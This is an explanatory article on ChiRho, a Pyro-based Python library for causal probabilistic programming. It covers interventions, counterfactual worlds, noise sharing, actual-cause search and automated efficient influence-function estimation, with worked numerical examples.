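# ChiRho: Basis Research Institute's library for causal probabilistic programming

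## What ChiRho is and the questions it answers

ChiRho is an open-source Python library for reasoning about cause and effect. The user writes a short program describing how some part of the world works, including the role of chance, and can then ask what would happen if someone changed one thing in it, or what would have happened if someone had changed it earlier. The Basis Research Institute, an American nonprofit, develops ChiRho as an extension of Pyro, a Python language for writing probabilistic models. According to the library's readme, *Causal Reasoning with ChiRho*, Basis built it because languages such as Pyro had become very capable, but the policymakers, scientists and AI researchers who might use them often had questions about causes, which Pyro alone does little to answer.

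On GitHub, Basis describes ChiRho as "An experimental language for causal reasoning". "Library" is also a fair description, because ChiRho installs like any other Python package and its models are Pyro programs. But it adds operations with their own meaning, which is most of what a small language does. Sam Witty, one of its core developers, said in a podcast interview with Andorra, *AI Assisted Causal Inference, with Sam Witty* (2025), that ChiRho is in a certain sense just a wrapper around Pyro programs.

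### Authors and releases

Zenna Tavares, Eli Bingham and Emily Mackevicius founded Basis. Its stated goals are to understand and build intelligence and to make society better at solving intractable problems. Tavares studies causal reasoning and probabilistic programming, Mackevicius is a neuroscientist, and Bingham co-created Pyro and was a senior research scientist at Uber AI Labs. Bingham's background partly explains why ChiRho extends Pyro rather than a rival. Witty, who calls Bingham arguably the lead developer and architect of ChiRho, told Andorra that familiarity with Pyro was one reason for the choice, and that Pyro's design also made it easy to extend.

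The ideas behind ChiRho predate its code. Starting in 2020, Bingham ran a roughly weekly reading group on the connections between causal inference and probabilistic programming. Witty's doctoral dissertation lists Tavares, Robert Ness, Alex Lew, Jeremy Zucker and Jimmy Koppel as the other regulars, and one of its chapters grew out of those discussions. Most of the group also co-wrote an opinion article outlining the general approach, and Witty took care to share the credit with them in the interview. Witty later became a senior research scientist at Basis and has since left to found a consultancy, Sorbus AI.

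Basis created the GitHub repository on 26 September 2022. The code is under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute it, including commercially, on light conditions. Version 0.2.0 added the first large extension, a module for systems that change continuously over time, according to Basis' *What's Changed*. The newest release on record is 0.3.0, which was still the latest on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, in July 2026. DepScope's *chirho*, an automated report on the package, gives its last update as 11 April 2025, probably the day 0.3.0 was uploaded. In July 2025 Witty called the library fairly stable and tentatively understood that Basis planned to rebuild the foundations of probabilistic programming systems.

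### Programs with chance in them

A probabilistic program is code that includes random choices. Each run produces one hypothetical situation, such as one in which one person smokes and another does not. Over many runs, the frequencies of these situations approach a probability distribution over all the program's variables, so the program is a compact description of that distribution.

Reasoning from observed variables back to unobserved ones is harder than simulating forwards, but more useful. Conditioning on an observation means fixing a variable at its observed value and updating the probabilities of everything else. Marginalising means averaging over variables that are not part of the question. Either can take enormous amounts of computation, so a probabilistic programming language comes with inference algorithms, some exact and most approximate, that carry out these operations for whatever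 model the user has written.

Pyro runs on top of PyTorch, a widely used library for deep learning, so a Pyro model can include neural networks. The user marks each random choice with the operation `sample`, giving the variable a name and a distribution. By default, Pyro draws a random value at that line, but if the user has supplied data for the variable, it uses the data instead. The same line can also draw ten thousand values at once, one for each member of a simulated population. Pyro does this with effect handlers, which are wrappers that change what an operation such as `sample` does while a program runs, without changing the program's code. ChiRho's main features also use effect handlers, so they combine readily with Pyro's own.

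### What makes a program a causal model

People who write probabilistic programs usually put causal information into them as well as a distribution, because they tend to write causes before effects and compute each variable from its causes. *Causal probabilistic programming without tears*, Basis' introductory tutorial for the library, starts from this observation. Its example program has three yes-or-no variables. The program first draws whether a person suffers from stress, then whether the person smokes, which depends on stress, and then whether the person gets cancer, which depends on both stress and smoking.

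The tutorial's numbers are invented, and chosen to mislead. Half the population is stressed. A stressed person smokes with probability 0.8, an unstressed one with probability 0.2. Cancer strikes stressed smokers with probability 0.85 and stressed non-smokers with probability 0.80; for the unstressed the figures are 0.15 and 0.10. Four in five smokers are therefore stressed, against one in five non-smokers, and the cancer rates come out as

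- smokers: 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.71
- non-smokers: 0.2 × 0.80 + 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.24

That is a difference of 47 percentage points, and anyone who took it for the effect of smoking would be badly wrong. Suppose instead that an experimenter forces people to smoke, or not to, whatever their stress. Half of each group is now stressed:

- forced to smoke: 0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.50
- forced not to smoke: 0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.45

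The average treatment effect, the mean outcome if everyone received the treatment minus the mean if nobody did, is 5 points. Stress accounts for the other 42. It is a confounder, a common cause of treatment and outcome that makes their association differ from the causal effect.

An intervention sets a variable to a value regardless of its usual causes, and is usually written do(*x*). The tutorial defines a causal model as one that specifies a family of probability distributions, one for each possible intervention. The family always includes the distribution for the empty intervention, in which no variable is set, which is what an ordinary run of the program produces. A purely statistical model specifies only this distribution.

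### Seeing, doing and imagining

Computer scientist Judea Pearl, who wrote the standard text *Causality*, arranged causal questions in a hierarchy of three levels. The first, seeing, concerns association, or whether one thing tends to accompany another. The second, doing, concerns interventions, or what happens if somebody changes something. The third, imagining, concerns counterfactuals, or what would have happened under an intervention, given what did happen.

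A small example from Wang, Stein and colleagues, in *Typed Abstractions for Causal Probabilistic Programming*, separates the three. (Bingham is one of the authors; the paper distils ChiRho's design into a library for another programming language, Haskell.) A car needs both fuel and a working battery to start. It has fuel with probability 0.8 and a working battery with probability 0.9, and the two are independent. That leaves four possible mornings:

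| Fuel | Battery | Probability | Does the car start? | Would it start with fuel added? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | works | 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 | yes | yes |
| yes | dead | 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 | no | no |
| no | works | 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 | no | yes |
| no | dead | 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 | no | no |

Seeing covers what someone can infer by only watching the car. It starts with probability 0.72 and fails with probability 0.28. On 20% of all mornings, the tank is empty and the car fails, so if the car fails to start, the probability that the tank is empty is 0.20/0.28, or about 0.71.

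If the owner refuels every night, the mornings with a working battery and no fuel become successes, and the probability of starting rises to 0.72 + 0.18 = 0.90, the probability that the battery works. Refueling every night is an example of doing. In this model, a passive observer could have found the same number by looking only at mornings when the tank had fuel (0.72/0.8 = 0.90), because nothing influences both the fuel and the battery. If owners who forget to refuel also neglect their batteries, the two figures differ, as they did for smoking.

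The counterfactual question is about one particular morning. The car did not start. Would it have started if the owner had refuelled it the night before? The answer is yes exactly when the battery was working, so the thing to compute is the probability of a working battery given the failure:

P(battery works | car did not start) = (0.9 × 0.2) / (1 − 0.9 × 0.8) = 0.18/0.28 = 9/14 ≈ 0.64

This is well below 0.90, though the imagined action is the same. The failure is evidence about the battery, and a counterfactual has to keep that evidence while changing the fuel. Wang and colleagues add that the answer depends on fuel and battery being independent, and that other causal assumptions would give a different number.

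### Where ordinary probabilistic programming stops

Ordinary conditioning gave the 9/14 without a special library, but a person did the causal part by noticing that "would it have started?" comes down to "was the battery working?". Wang and colleagues call this reasoning by inspection and point out that it suits only simple examples. They write that probabilistic programming by itself is on the level of seeing, and that the levels are mathematically distinct, so without further assumptions nobody can in general answer a question about doing from information about seeing alone.

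The stress example shows why. A second program could draw smoking first, with probability 0.5, and then draw stress, with probability 0.8 for smokers and 0.2 for everybody else. Cancer depends on both as before. The two programs define the same distribution over stress, smoking and cancer, so they are interchangeable to an inference algorithm that uses only distributions. But if everyone is forced to smoke, stress stays at 50% in the original program and rises to 80% in the second, while cancer is at 50% in the original and 71% in the second. The results differ because the programs generate their variables differently, and the distribution alone doesn't record how they were generated.

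A model can likewise predict the effect of an intervention without determining the answer to a counterfactual. Suppose the car model omits the battery and simply specifies that a car with fuel starts with probability 0.9 and a car without fuel never starts. The car still starts 72% of the time, and 90% of the time if the owner always refuels. But after a failed start, the model no longer determines the probability that the car would have started if the owner had refuelled. That probability is 0.90 if the randomness is drawn again for the refuelled car, and 9/14, as before, if the randomness from that morning is kept. Randomness that comes from outside the model's mechanisms and is unchanged by an intervention is called exogenous noise, and a counterfactual has no definite answer until the modeller specifies that noise.

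A causal program therefore has to expose more of how it arrives at its results, which Wang and colleagues call its "intension", than a purely probabilistic program does. Pyro partly supports this with a basic operation for intervening on a `sample` statement, but Basis' *Design Notes* describe the operation as too limited to be convenient for most practical causal problems. Users can also rewrite the program by hand for every question, as the ChiRho tutorial does at first. ChiRho automates the rewriting. It applies the intervention and keeps the factual and counterfactual versions of the variables side by side, so that Pyro's inference algorithms can then be used on the result. Earlier languages were also designed to do this, including MultiVerse (2020) and OmegaC (Tavares et al., 2021).

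The readme illustrates the library's range with questions about COVID-19, two of which correspond directly to the upper levels of Pearl's causal hierarchy. One is how many people will end up in hospital if the United States imposes a national mask mandate, which is a question about intervention. The other is how many people would have caught the virus last month under a mandate, given that 100,000 did. This question is counterfactual because the 100,000 infections are evidence about how the disease was spreading at the time.

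The remaining two questions are less straightforward. "Why were 100,000 people infected?" asks for an explanation and is ambiguous as it stands. Witty makes it precise by searching through possible counterfactual worlds for changes that would have changed the outcome, and describes this as close to the limit of what ChiRho can do. The other question is which personal attributes influence the risk of hospitalisation, where the causal structure itself is unknown. ChiRho takes a Bayesian approach, in which the user assigns probabilities to several candidate models and inference shifts probability towards the ones that fit the data. Whether this can succeed depends on the kind of data, because no amount of purely observational data could distinguish the program that draws stress first from its counterpart that draws smoking first.

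## How interventions and counterfactuals are computed

In the tutorial's smoking model, cancer strikes 71% of smokers and 24% of non-smokers when people choose for themselves, but 50% and 45% when an experimenter chooses for them. Both comparisons use the same four cancer probabilities and differ only in how they weight stressed and unstressed people. With *c* for cancer, *s* for smoking and *t* for stress:

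- P(c | s) = P(c | s, t) × P(t | s) + P(c | s, not t) × P(not t | s)
- P(c | do(s)) = P(c | s, t) × P(t) + P(c | s, not t) × P(not t)

When people choose for themselves, the weights are the shares of stressed and unstressed people among smokers, 0.8 and 0.2. Under an intervention they are the shares in the whole population, 0.5 and 0.5. The rates for non-smokers follow in the same way. (Basis' tutorial has a typo in its formula for 0.71. It prints the stressed smokers' cancer probability in both terms, which would give 0.85.)

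The formula for P(c | do(s)) is Pearl's backdoor adjustment. It works here because stress is the only confounder and the model includes it. ChiRho simulates an intervention by changing the program and running it, so it doesn't need such a formula. This also works for programs too complicated to solve by hand.

### Rewriting a model with `do`

The tutorial first makes the change manually by adding a line after the one that draws `smokes`. The new line overwrites the result with a value the experimenter chooses, and everything further down uses that value. ChiRho's `do` function has the same effect without editing the original program. The call `do(causal_model, {"smokes": 1})` takes that program and returns a new one in which everybody smokes. It uses an effect handler, which lets the `sample` statement named "smokes" run and then replaces its value before the rest of the program receives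 it.

The handler finds variables by name, so users can apply it to any Pyro model. According to *Interventional*, Basis' reference page for this module, that includes programs written without causal questions in mind. The output of `do` is also a program, so users can build on it. The tutorial, for instance, simulates a randomised trial by drawing each person's smoking status from a coin flip and passing the results to `do`.

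Pyro has its own `do`, but according to Pyro's source code, it accepts only numbers and tensors (PyTorch's multidimensional arrays) as new values. ChiRho's `do` also accepts a function of the old value, so a user can ask what would happen if every patient took half their usual dose. It is built on a more basic operation, `intervene`, which the modeller can apply to any value inside a program, including one that the program computes rather than samples from a distribution.

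The more important difference is that Pyro's `do` gives each person's outcome only under the intervention. It still samples the value the variable would have had without the intervention, but no later line of the model uses that value. To get outcomes without the intervention, the user has to run the original model separately, and that run samples a new population of different people.

Swapping one value gives the right answer only if everything else in the model still holds when somebody intervenes. Basis calls this assumption autonomy. In the smoking model, it means that forced smokers get cancer at the same rate as voluntary smokers with the same level of stress, and that half the population is still stressed. If being forced to smoke were itself stressful, and 70% of forced smokers ended up stressed, their true cancer rate would be 0.7 × 0.85 + 0.3 × 0.15 = 0.64, but `do` would still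 give 0.50. The program cannot detect this error because it is in the model's description of the world.

### Splitting a program into worlds

To compare what happened with what would have happened, ChiRho has to run both versions of events together. The handler `MultiWorldCounterfactual` does this. Take a stressed person who chooses not to smoke, and an intervention that makes them smoke:

1. The program draws `stress` and gets 1. No intervention has happened yet, so there is only one value, and both worlds will use it.
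2. The program draws `smokes` and gets 0, and `do` supplies a 1. Instead of discarding the 0, the handler stacks both values along a new dimension of the tensor, giving (0, 1). Position 0 is the factual world and position 1 the counterfactual one.
3. The program looks up the probability of cancer. It now has two values for `smokes` and one for `stress`, so PyTorch reuses the single value for both worlds, a standard operation called broadcasting. The result is (0.80, 0.85).
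4. The program draws `cancer` once for each world, and might get (0, 1).

The same steps work for ten thousand people at once, because the worlds are laid out along one more dimension, alongside the one for individuals. The modeller doesn't have to specify which variables to copy, because anything computed from a split value is also split and everything else stays shared between worlds.

ChiRho labels the new dimension with the name of the variable, so users needn't remember its position. `IndexSet(smokes={1})` denotes the world where smoking was intervened on, and `gather(cancer, IndexSet(smokes={1}))` retrieves the cancer outcomes from that world. `indices_of` lists the interventions that affect a value. For `cancer` it returns both worlds of `smokes`, and for `stress` it returns an empty set. If a user requests the counterfactual value of `stress`, `gather` returns its only value, since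 Basis defines an unsplit value as one that is the same in every world.

Each further intervention adds a dimension. Intervening on two variables produces four worlds (one with neither intervention, one with only the first, one with only the second, and one with both), and intervening on ten would produce 1,024. Basis' *Design Notes* describe an older handler, `TwinWorldCounterfactual`, which has only two worlds, one with no interventions and one with all of them. Two worlds are enough for a single treatment, but not for questions about how a treatment works. Mediation analysis, for example, may need one world in which a variable takes the value it would have had in another world. The current tutorials use `MultiWorldCounterfactual`.

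Observations need different treatment from interventions because people only observe the factual world. If ChiRho applied the observed cancer outcomes to both worlds, the counterfactual outcomes would equal the factual ones and every effect would be zero. ChiRho therefore has its own version of Pyro's `condition`, which fixes values in the factual world only. In the tutorial's check, the factual values of `smokes` and `cancer` match the data exactly after conditioning, and the counterfactual values do not.

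These operations solve the car problem even if the user doesn't recognize that the answer depends on the battery. An intervention splits the fuel variable between the factual and counterfactual worlds, both worlds share the battery, and the observation that the car failed to start applies to the factual world. Wang and colleagues show with their Haskell version that ordinary probabilistic inference then gives a probability of 9/14 for the counterfactual world.

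### When the worlds share noise

The car example works neatly because all its randomness is in the fuel and the battery, which the program draws before anything depends on the intervention. The smoking model instead draws `cancer` after the split, separately for each world.

In a simpler model, *y* = *a* + noise, where the noise is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Suppose *y* was 2 when *a* was 0, and we want to know what *y* would have been if *a* had been 1. The noise must have been 2, so if it is unchanged, *y* would have been exactly 3. Another ChiRho tutorial, *Deep structural causal model counterfactuals*, gives Pearl's names for the three steps: abduction (infer the noise from the observation), action (apply the intervention) and prediction (compute the outcome with the inferred noise).

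The most natural way to write this model in Pyro, as the single draw `y = sample("y", Normal(a, 1))`, doesn't produce 3. Once *a* has been split into (0, 1), the distribution has two means, and Pyro makes two independent draws. Conditioning fixes the first at 2 but has no influence on the second, which is a fresh draw around 1, usually between −1 and 3.

The remedy is to draw the noise on its own line:

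- `u = sample("u", Normal(0, 1))`
- `y = a + u`

The program now draws `u` without using *a*, so there is only one `u`, and both worlds share it. Rewriting a random draw as a fixed function of noise is called reparameterization. Pyro can do it automatically for some distributions. `LocScaleReparam` handles distributions that stretch and shift standard noise, such as the normal, and `TransformReparam` handles other invertible functions of noise. Pyro includes these tools to make inference more efficient. In ChiRho, they can also make worlds share noise.

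#### Averages and individuals

Without shared noise, ChiRho still gets average effects right. If *Y*₁ and *Y*₀ are a person's outcomes with and without treatment, the average treatment effect is

E[*Y*₁ − *Y*₀] = E[*Y*₁] − E[*Y*₀]

and each term on the right depends on one world only. How the noise in one world relates to the noise in the other makes no difference. The same holds for averages within any group defined before the intervention, such as stressed people.

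Claims about individuals are another matter. To give the smoking model shared noise, draw a number *u* between 0 and 1 for each person, with every value equally likely, and let the person get cancer if *u* is below their probability of cancer. This leaves all the model's probabilities as they were. Now consider how many people would get cancer in one world but not in the other:

| | Separate draws | Shared *u* |
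|---|---|---|
| Cancer only if they smoke | 15.25% | 5% |
| Cancer only if they do not smoke | 10.25% | 0% |
| Average treatment effect | 5 points | 5 points |

If the version with separate draws is read as a claim about individuals, it implies that smoking would protect one person in ten from cancer, but this result is an artefact of sampling twice.

The gap is larger still for a particular person. Consider the probability that a stressed non-smoker who stayed healthy would have got cancer if they had smoked. With separate draws, it is 0.85, the same as for any stressed smoker, because their good health doesn't affect the calculation. With a shared *u*, their good health implies that *u* is at least 0.80, and they would have got cancer as a smoker only if *u* was below 0.85. The probability is therefore 0.05/0.20 = 0.25.

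Even the 0.25 figure depends on how the modeller wrote the noise. Suppose smokers still get cancer when *u* is below 0.85, but stressed non-smokers now get it when *u* is above 0.20. Their probability of cancer is still 0.80, so no observation or experiment on smoking and cancer could distinguish the two models. But a healthy stressed non-smoker now has a *u* of 0.20 or less, and would certainly have got cancer as a smoker. Reparameterization therefore guarantees that the worlds share noise, but not that the noise affects outcomes as it does in reality. Assuming that smoking never prevents cancer rules out the second model and gives 0.25.

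Basis acknowledges that many researchers consider counterfactual estimates for individuals entirely implausible, but holds that a tool should let users derive conclusions from their assumptions, however strong. That seems reasonable for a programming language, but it relies heavily on users understanding what they have assumed, and a `sample` statement can assume independent noise without anyone intending it. *Counterfactual spaces* (Park, Yang and Icard, 2026) makes the relationship between worlds an explicit part of the mathematics, ranging from independent to fully synchronised. On that view, separate draws are also a legitimate model, though rarely the one people have in mind when they ask what would have happened to a particular person.

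#### The cost of explicit noise

Writing out the noise makes inference harder. In the rewritten model, *y* is a fixed function of *a* and *u*, and a randomly drawn *u* will almost never reproduce the observed 2 exactly. If the function is invertible, a program can solve for the noise directly, here by subtracting *a* from *y*. For other cases, ChiRho offers soft conditioning, an approximate method described in Basis' *Observational*. It accepts values of *y* close to the observed one and gives them lower scores the further away they are.

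The tutorial on deep structural causal models uses the invertible approach on 5,421 images of handwritten fives, altered so that stroke thickness affects brightness and both affect the image. The model uses normalizing flows, neural networks designed to be invertible, so the user can run the network backwards to recover the noise behind a given image, then ask what the same five would have looked like with a thicker stroke. In the resulting pictures, thickness increases while brightness stays roughly constant, and vice versa. Basis presents this as qualitative evidence that the model has approximately recovered the mechanisms. The example is favourable because the model was given the correct causal structure and each mechanism involves only simple, steadily increasing effects.

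The unsigned *Exogenation Design Document* proposes letting users write the ordinary one-line model and having ChiRho share the noise automatically. It describes the present behaviour as a mismatch with the standard theory that forces users to write more awkward programs. Its first attempt fails because PyTorch expands the noise to match the number of worlds before drawing it, so each world gets a separate draw again. The document sketches some workarounds, but several parts are still marked as unfinished. Yes-or-no and other categorical outcomes need extra work because many values of the noise lead to the same result, so there is no single value to recover.

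### Changes over time and actual causes

ChiRho's dynamical module applies interventions to models written as differential equations. Basis' tutorial *Causal reasoning in dynamical systems* models an epidemic in a population of 100 million, where infected people recover at a rate of 0.5 a month and pass on the disease at a rate of 0.03 times the number of susceptible people, in millions. To intervene at a given time, ChiRho runs the simulation up to that point, changes the state and continues from there. `StaticIntervention` does this at a set time, such as for a lockdown that cuts transmission by 75% from the end of the first month to the end of the second. `DynamicIntervention` does it when the state meets a condition. In the tutorial, a lockdown that cuts transmission by 90% begins when 30 million people are infected and ends when 20 million have recovered. During this lockdown each infected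 person infects at most 0.003 × 100 = 0.3 others a month, which is less than the recovery rate, so infections start to fall immediately. `DynamicIntervention` takes more computation because the solver has to find the exact moment when the condition is met, and Basis recommends set times wherever the timing doesn't depend on the state of the epidemic.

The explainable module searches for actual causes, the events that brought about a particular outcome. Checking whether the outcome would have happened without an event can miss a cause when there is a backup. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it. Without her throw, Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle anyway. The modified Halpern-Pearl definition, which is covered in one of the examples in Basis' documentation, solves this by allowing some other facts, called witnesses,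 to be held as they actually were. Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. If that is held fixed and Suzy doesn't throw, the bottle survives, so her throw was a cause. The definition also requires a cause to contain no unnecessary parts.

Checking every combination of possible causes and witnesses quickly becomes impractical, since 20 candidate causes alone have more than a million subsets. ChiRho's `SearchForExplanation` samples combinations instead. By default, each candidate has an even chance of being changed on each run, and a similar random choice decides which witnesses to hold fixed. In one counterfactual world, the handler changes the selected causes and checks whether the outcome changes. In another, it sets them to their actual values and checks whether the outcome stays the same. Combinations that pass both tests get a higher score, so Pyro's inference algorithms can search for explanations.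 The modified definition doesn't require the second test, which checks whether the causes were sufficient. Basis' *Causal Explanations in Models with Continuous Random Variables* combines this search with a differential-equation model of an epidemic.

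## How causal effects are estimated from data

The modeller chose the probabilities in the smoking model, but in practice they have to come from data. Users can estimate them with Pyro's Bayesian inference, and ChiRho's robust module can correct a fitted model's estimate of a particular effect.

### Bayesian estimation

Bayesian statistics gives every unknown number a probability distribution, called the prior before anyone looks at the data and the posterior afterwards. The smoking model has seven unknown probabilities: one for stress, two for smoking (with and without stress) and four for cancer. Basis's introductory tutorial gives each a uniform prior between 0 and 1. The resulting prior for the average treatment effect (ATE) is centred on zero and very wide.

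The tutorial then splits the model into a factual world and one where people are forced to smoke, and conditions the factual world on the data, as before. Both worlds use the same seven probabilities, so anything learned about them from the factual data also applies to the other world.

To try this out, Basis simulates 10,000 people with new settings. Half are stressed. Stressed people smoke with probability 0.6 and unstressed people with probability 0.3. Non-smokers get cancer with probability 0.1 whatever their stress, while smokers get it with probability 0.9 if stressed and 0.3 if not. Two-thirds of smokers are therefore stressed, which gives

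- raw gap in cancer rates: (2/3 × 0.9 + 1/3 × 0.3) − 0.1 = 0.60
- true ATE: (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) − 0.1 = 0.50

Most models have no formula for the posterior, so the tutorial uses Pyro's variational inference, which searches a simple family of distributions for the one closest to the posterior. In this family, each of the seven unknowns has its own normal distribution, on a transformed scale that keeps the probabilities between 0 and 1. Pyro adjusts their centres and widths over 1,000 steps, and most of the improvement comes in the first hundred.

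Basis plots the posterior for the average treatment effect beside the prior and the true value but gives no numerical estimate. The model is simple enough that the exact posterior can be calculated. With 10,000 people, its standard deviation is about 0.008 and its centre should be within one or two percentage points of 0.50, so it recovers the causal effect and excludes the raw gap of 0.60. The test is easy because the fitted model has the same structure as the program that generated the data, and the data include everyone's stress.

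The tutorial also shows how to express uncertainty about the causal structure. Another program chooses at random between a model where smoking influences cancer and one where cancer influences smoking. In the second model, forcing people to smoke never changes their risk of cancer, so half of the prior probability is on an effect of exactly zero. Basis doesn't fit this program to data. If it did, the other half would concentrate around 0.50. The probability at zero would remain, because observational data alone could not rule out either model, as with the two orderings of stress and smoking.

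### Why a fitted model can get one effect wrong

Seven probabilities are easy to estimate from data on 10,000 people. Estimation is harder when a model has hundreds of parameters and the user cares about only one. Statisticians call the others nuisance parameters. An estimate computed directly from the fitted model is called a plug-in estimate.

Suppose fifty confounders each increase both the chance of treatment and the outcome. To avoid overfitting, the fitting procedure shrinks all their coefficients towards zero, usually with a prior. This can improve predictions, since slightly underestimating a coefficient does them little harm. But the underestimates all bias the treatment effect upwards, because the model attributes part of the confounders' effect on the outcome to the treatment.

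The usual remedy is to fit the model on one part of the data and use the rest to correct the estimate. An influence function gives each held-out data point a number that measures how the target would respond if the fitted distribution shifted slightly towards that point. The correction is the average of these numbers. If the target is the mean of *Y*, the influence of a data point is its value of *Y* minus the fitted mean, so adding the correction replaces the fitted mean with the held-out mean. *Pulling back the curtain* (2025), a guide for epidemiologists, describes the influence function as a kind of derivative that captures an estimator's first-order error.

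For the ATE, in a model where treatment has the same effect on everyone, each person contributes

(*A*/π − (1 − *A*)/(1 − π)) × (*Y* − μ)

where *A* is 1 for treated people and 0 for others, π is the fitted probability of treatment given the person's confounders, and μ is the fitted prediction of their outcome. If treated people do worse than predicted, the estimate goes down. People whose treatment was unlikely count for more, because they are scarce in the data. Statisticians call this correction doubly robust, since in large samples the estimate is right if either the treatment model or the outcome model is right.

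A target can have several influence functions. The efficient influence function is the one that gives the smallest variance in large samples. Statisticians have traditionally found it by solving integral equations by hand for each new combination of model and target, and have written papers to derive a single one.

### Monte Carlo Efficient Influence Functions

ChiRho's robust module automates this derivation. Agrawal, Witty and colleagues (2024), a team of four from Basis that includes Bingham, describe the method in *Automated Efficient Estimation using Monte Carlo Efficient Influence Functions*, which was a spotlight poster at the machine learning conference NeurIPS. They call it MC-EIF. It relies on a known formula for models with a finite number of parameters:

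influence of *x* = (gradient of the target)ᵀ × (Fisher information)⁻¹ × (gradient of the log-likelihood at *x*)

Both gradients are with respect to the model's parameters. Reading from right to left:

- The gradient of the log-likelihood shows which way the parameters would have to move to make the data point *x* more probable. PyTorch computes it by automatic differentiation, the technique used to train neural networks.
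- The Fisher information measures how precisely data pin down the parameters, so its inverse converts that direction into a change of the right size. MC-EIF estimates it by simulating data from the fitted model, multiplying each simulated point's log-likelihood gradient by its own transpose, and averaging.
- The gradient of the target shows how the answer responds to a change in the parameters. The user writes code that estimates the target by simulation, and PyTorch differentiates through that code.

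One example is a normal distribution with unknown mean *m* and variance 1, where the target is *m*². The gradient of the target is 2*m*, the Fisher information is 1, and the gradient of the log-likelihood is *x* − *m*, so the influence of a data point *x* is 2*m*(*x* − *m*). If the fitted mean is 1.0 and the held-out data have a mean of 1.2, the correction is 2 × 1.0 × 0.2 = 0.40, and the estimate moves from 1.00 to 1.40. This is 0.04 below the square of the held-out mean, 1.44, because a first-order correction ignores the squared difference between the two means, 0.2².

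The formula is decades old, but Agrawal and colleagues note that statisticians have used it mainly for theory. One obstacle to using it in practice is the size of the Fisher information matrix, which would have a trillion entries for a model with a million parameters. MC-EIF avoids building the matrix by using the conjugate gradient algorithm, which needs only the product of the matrix with one vector at a time. Automatic differentiation computes these products efficiently.

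#### Assumptions and guarantees

The likelihood and the target must both vary smoothly with the parameters. Models with hidden yes-or-no variables may therefore need rewriting first, for instance by averaging over those variables. The Fisher information must also be invertible, which fails if two parameters have indistinguishable effects on the data.

Under these conditions and some technical limits on extreme values, Agrawal and colleagues prove that the error in the influence function is, with high probability, at most proportional to √(*p* log *p* / *M*), where *p* is the number of parameters and *M* is the number of simulated data points. If *M* grows faster than *N* × *p* log *p*, where *N* is the size of the dataset, the difference between the corrected estimate and one based on the exact formula becomes negligible compared with the usual sampling error as *N* grows. The constants are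 unknown, so users can't calculate from the theorem how many points to simulate.

The guarantee covers the one-step estimator, which adds the average influence to the plug-in estimate. It also covers common cases of double machine learning, which builds the influence function into the equation that defines the target. MC-EIF also works with targeted minimum loss estimation (TMLE), which adjusts the fitted distribution and then recomputes the target, but the paper has no matching theorem for it. In each case MC-EIF supplies only the influence function, so an estimator that performs badly with the exact formula will also perform badly with MC-EIF.

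#### Experiments

The main experiment estimates an ATE whose true value is zero, using 500 training points with 200 confounders, and repeats this on 100 simulated datasets. MC-EIF and the exact formula give nearly the same estimates with each of the three estimators. In a related test with 10,000 simulated points, the error grows with the number of parameters about as fast as the theorem predicts.

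The choice of estimator matters more. In the preprint, the one-step estimator improves on the plug-in by over 30%. Double machine learning does worst, possibly because the team used a single split of the data instead of rotating the held-out part, but it comes much closer to the true effect on a standard benchmark based on the Infant Health and Development Program.

Earlier attempts to automate this used finite differences, which means shifting the fitted distribution slightly towards a data point, recomputing the target and dividing the change by the size of the shift. The user has to choose the size of the shift and the amount of smoothing around the point. Agrawal and colleagues compare the methods on the expected density of a normal distribution, which is the average height of its curve at points drawn from it. MC-EIF closely matches the exact answer, while the finite-difference results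 depend heavily on the two settings. For models with more than two parameters, the team could not get stable finite-difference results in a reasonable time.

However, the two methods approximate different influence functions. Finite differences approximate the one for a distribution of any shape, while MC-EIF approximates the one for the user's model. Suppose that model fixes the standard deviation at 1. The expected density is then 0.282 whatever the mean, so the MC-EIF correction is always zero. If the true standard deviation is 1.2, the correct value is 0.235. MC-EIF would leave the estimate at 0.282, whereas the unrestricted influence function would move it to 0.229. MC-EIF can therefore correct for badly estimated parameters, but not reliably for a model of the wrong form.

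The last experiment estimates the mix of 25 assets with the lowest variance, a target for which the team knew of no existing efficient estimator. The 25 portfolio weights depend on a covariance matrix with 325 distinct entries. Over 50 simulated datasets of 1,000 observations each, the one-step correction reduces the typical error in the weights from 0.14 to 0.08, and a measure of excess volatility from 2.60 to 1.86. The experiment compares the correction only with the plug-in estimate, not with the specialised methods that financial analysts use for covariance matrices. But it does show the main advantage of MC-EIF, which is that nobody had to derive anything for the new target.

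### The robust module in use

Basis' *Automated doubly robust estimation with ChiRho* gives an example in code. The user writes a Pyro model, fits it, and defines the average treatment effect as a short function that applies `do` and averages the difference between worlds. The user then passes that function and the held-out data to `one_step_corrected_estimator` to get the corrected estimate. To study another target, the user can write another function without refitting the model.

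The example, which resembles the paper's main experiment, has 100 simulated datasets, each with 500 people for fitting and 500 held out. Of the 200 candidate confounders, 50 affect both treatment and outcome. The true ATE is zero, but simply comparing treated with untreated people would give about 0.83.

| Estimate | Mean over 100 datasets | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Plug-in | 0.31 | 0.11 |
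| Corrected with the exact formula | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Corrected with MC-EIF | 0.20 | 0.11 |

MC-EIF with 20,000 simulated points matches the formula, so the automation works. But the correction removes only about a third of the plug-in's bias, leaving a mean of 0.20, still far from zero. Agrawal and colleagues attribute the remaining bias in their version of the experiment to the large number of confounders, and note that the exact formula doesn't remove it either. With 500 people and 200 confounders, the models of treatment and outcome are both poor, and their errors are too large for a first-order correction to fix.

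The comparison also favours the correction because the plug-in estimate uses 500 people and the corrected estimate uses 1,000. A standard approximation for this type of regression predicts a plug-in estimate of 0.32 from 500 people, close to the 0.31 that Basis found, and 0.18 from 1,000. In this example, fitting the model to all the data would probably have worked at least as well as holding half of it back for a correction. The example is good evidence that ChiRho computes influence functions accurately, but it gives users with this kind of data little reason to use them.

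### Dimple and later work

In *Simplifying debiased inference via automatic differentiation and probabilistic programming*, Luedtke (2024) automates the same task without requiring a parametric model. His Python package is based on a method he calls Dimple. The user builds the target from ready-made pieces such as means, conditional means, variances and densities. Each piece comes with a derivative, and the software combines these derivatives using a version of the chain rule. It estimates the nuisance quantities with flexible methods, mainly gradient-boosted decision trees, and returns an estimate with a 95% confidence interval.

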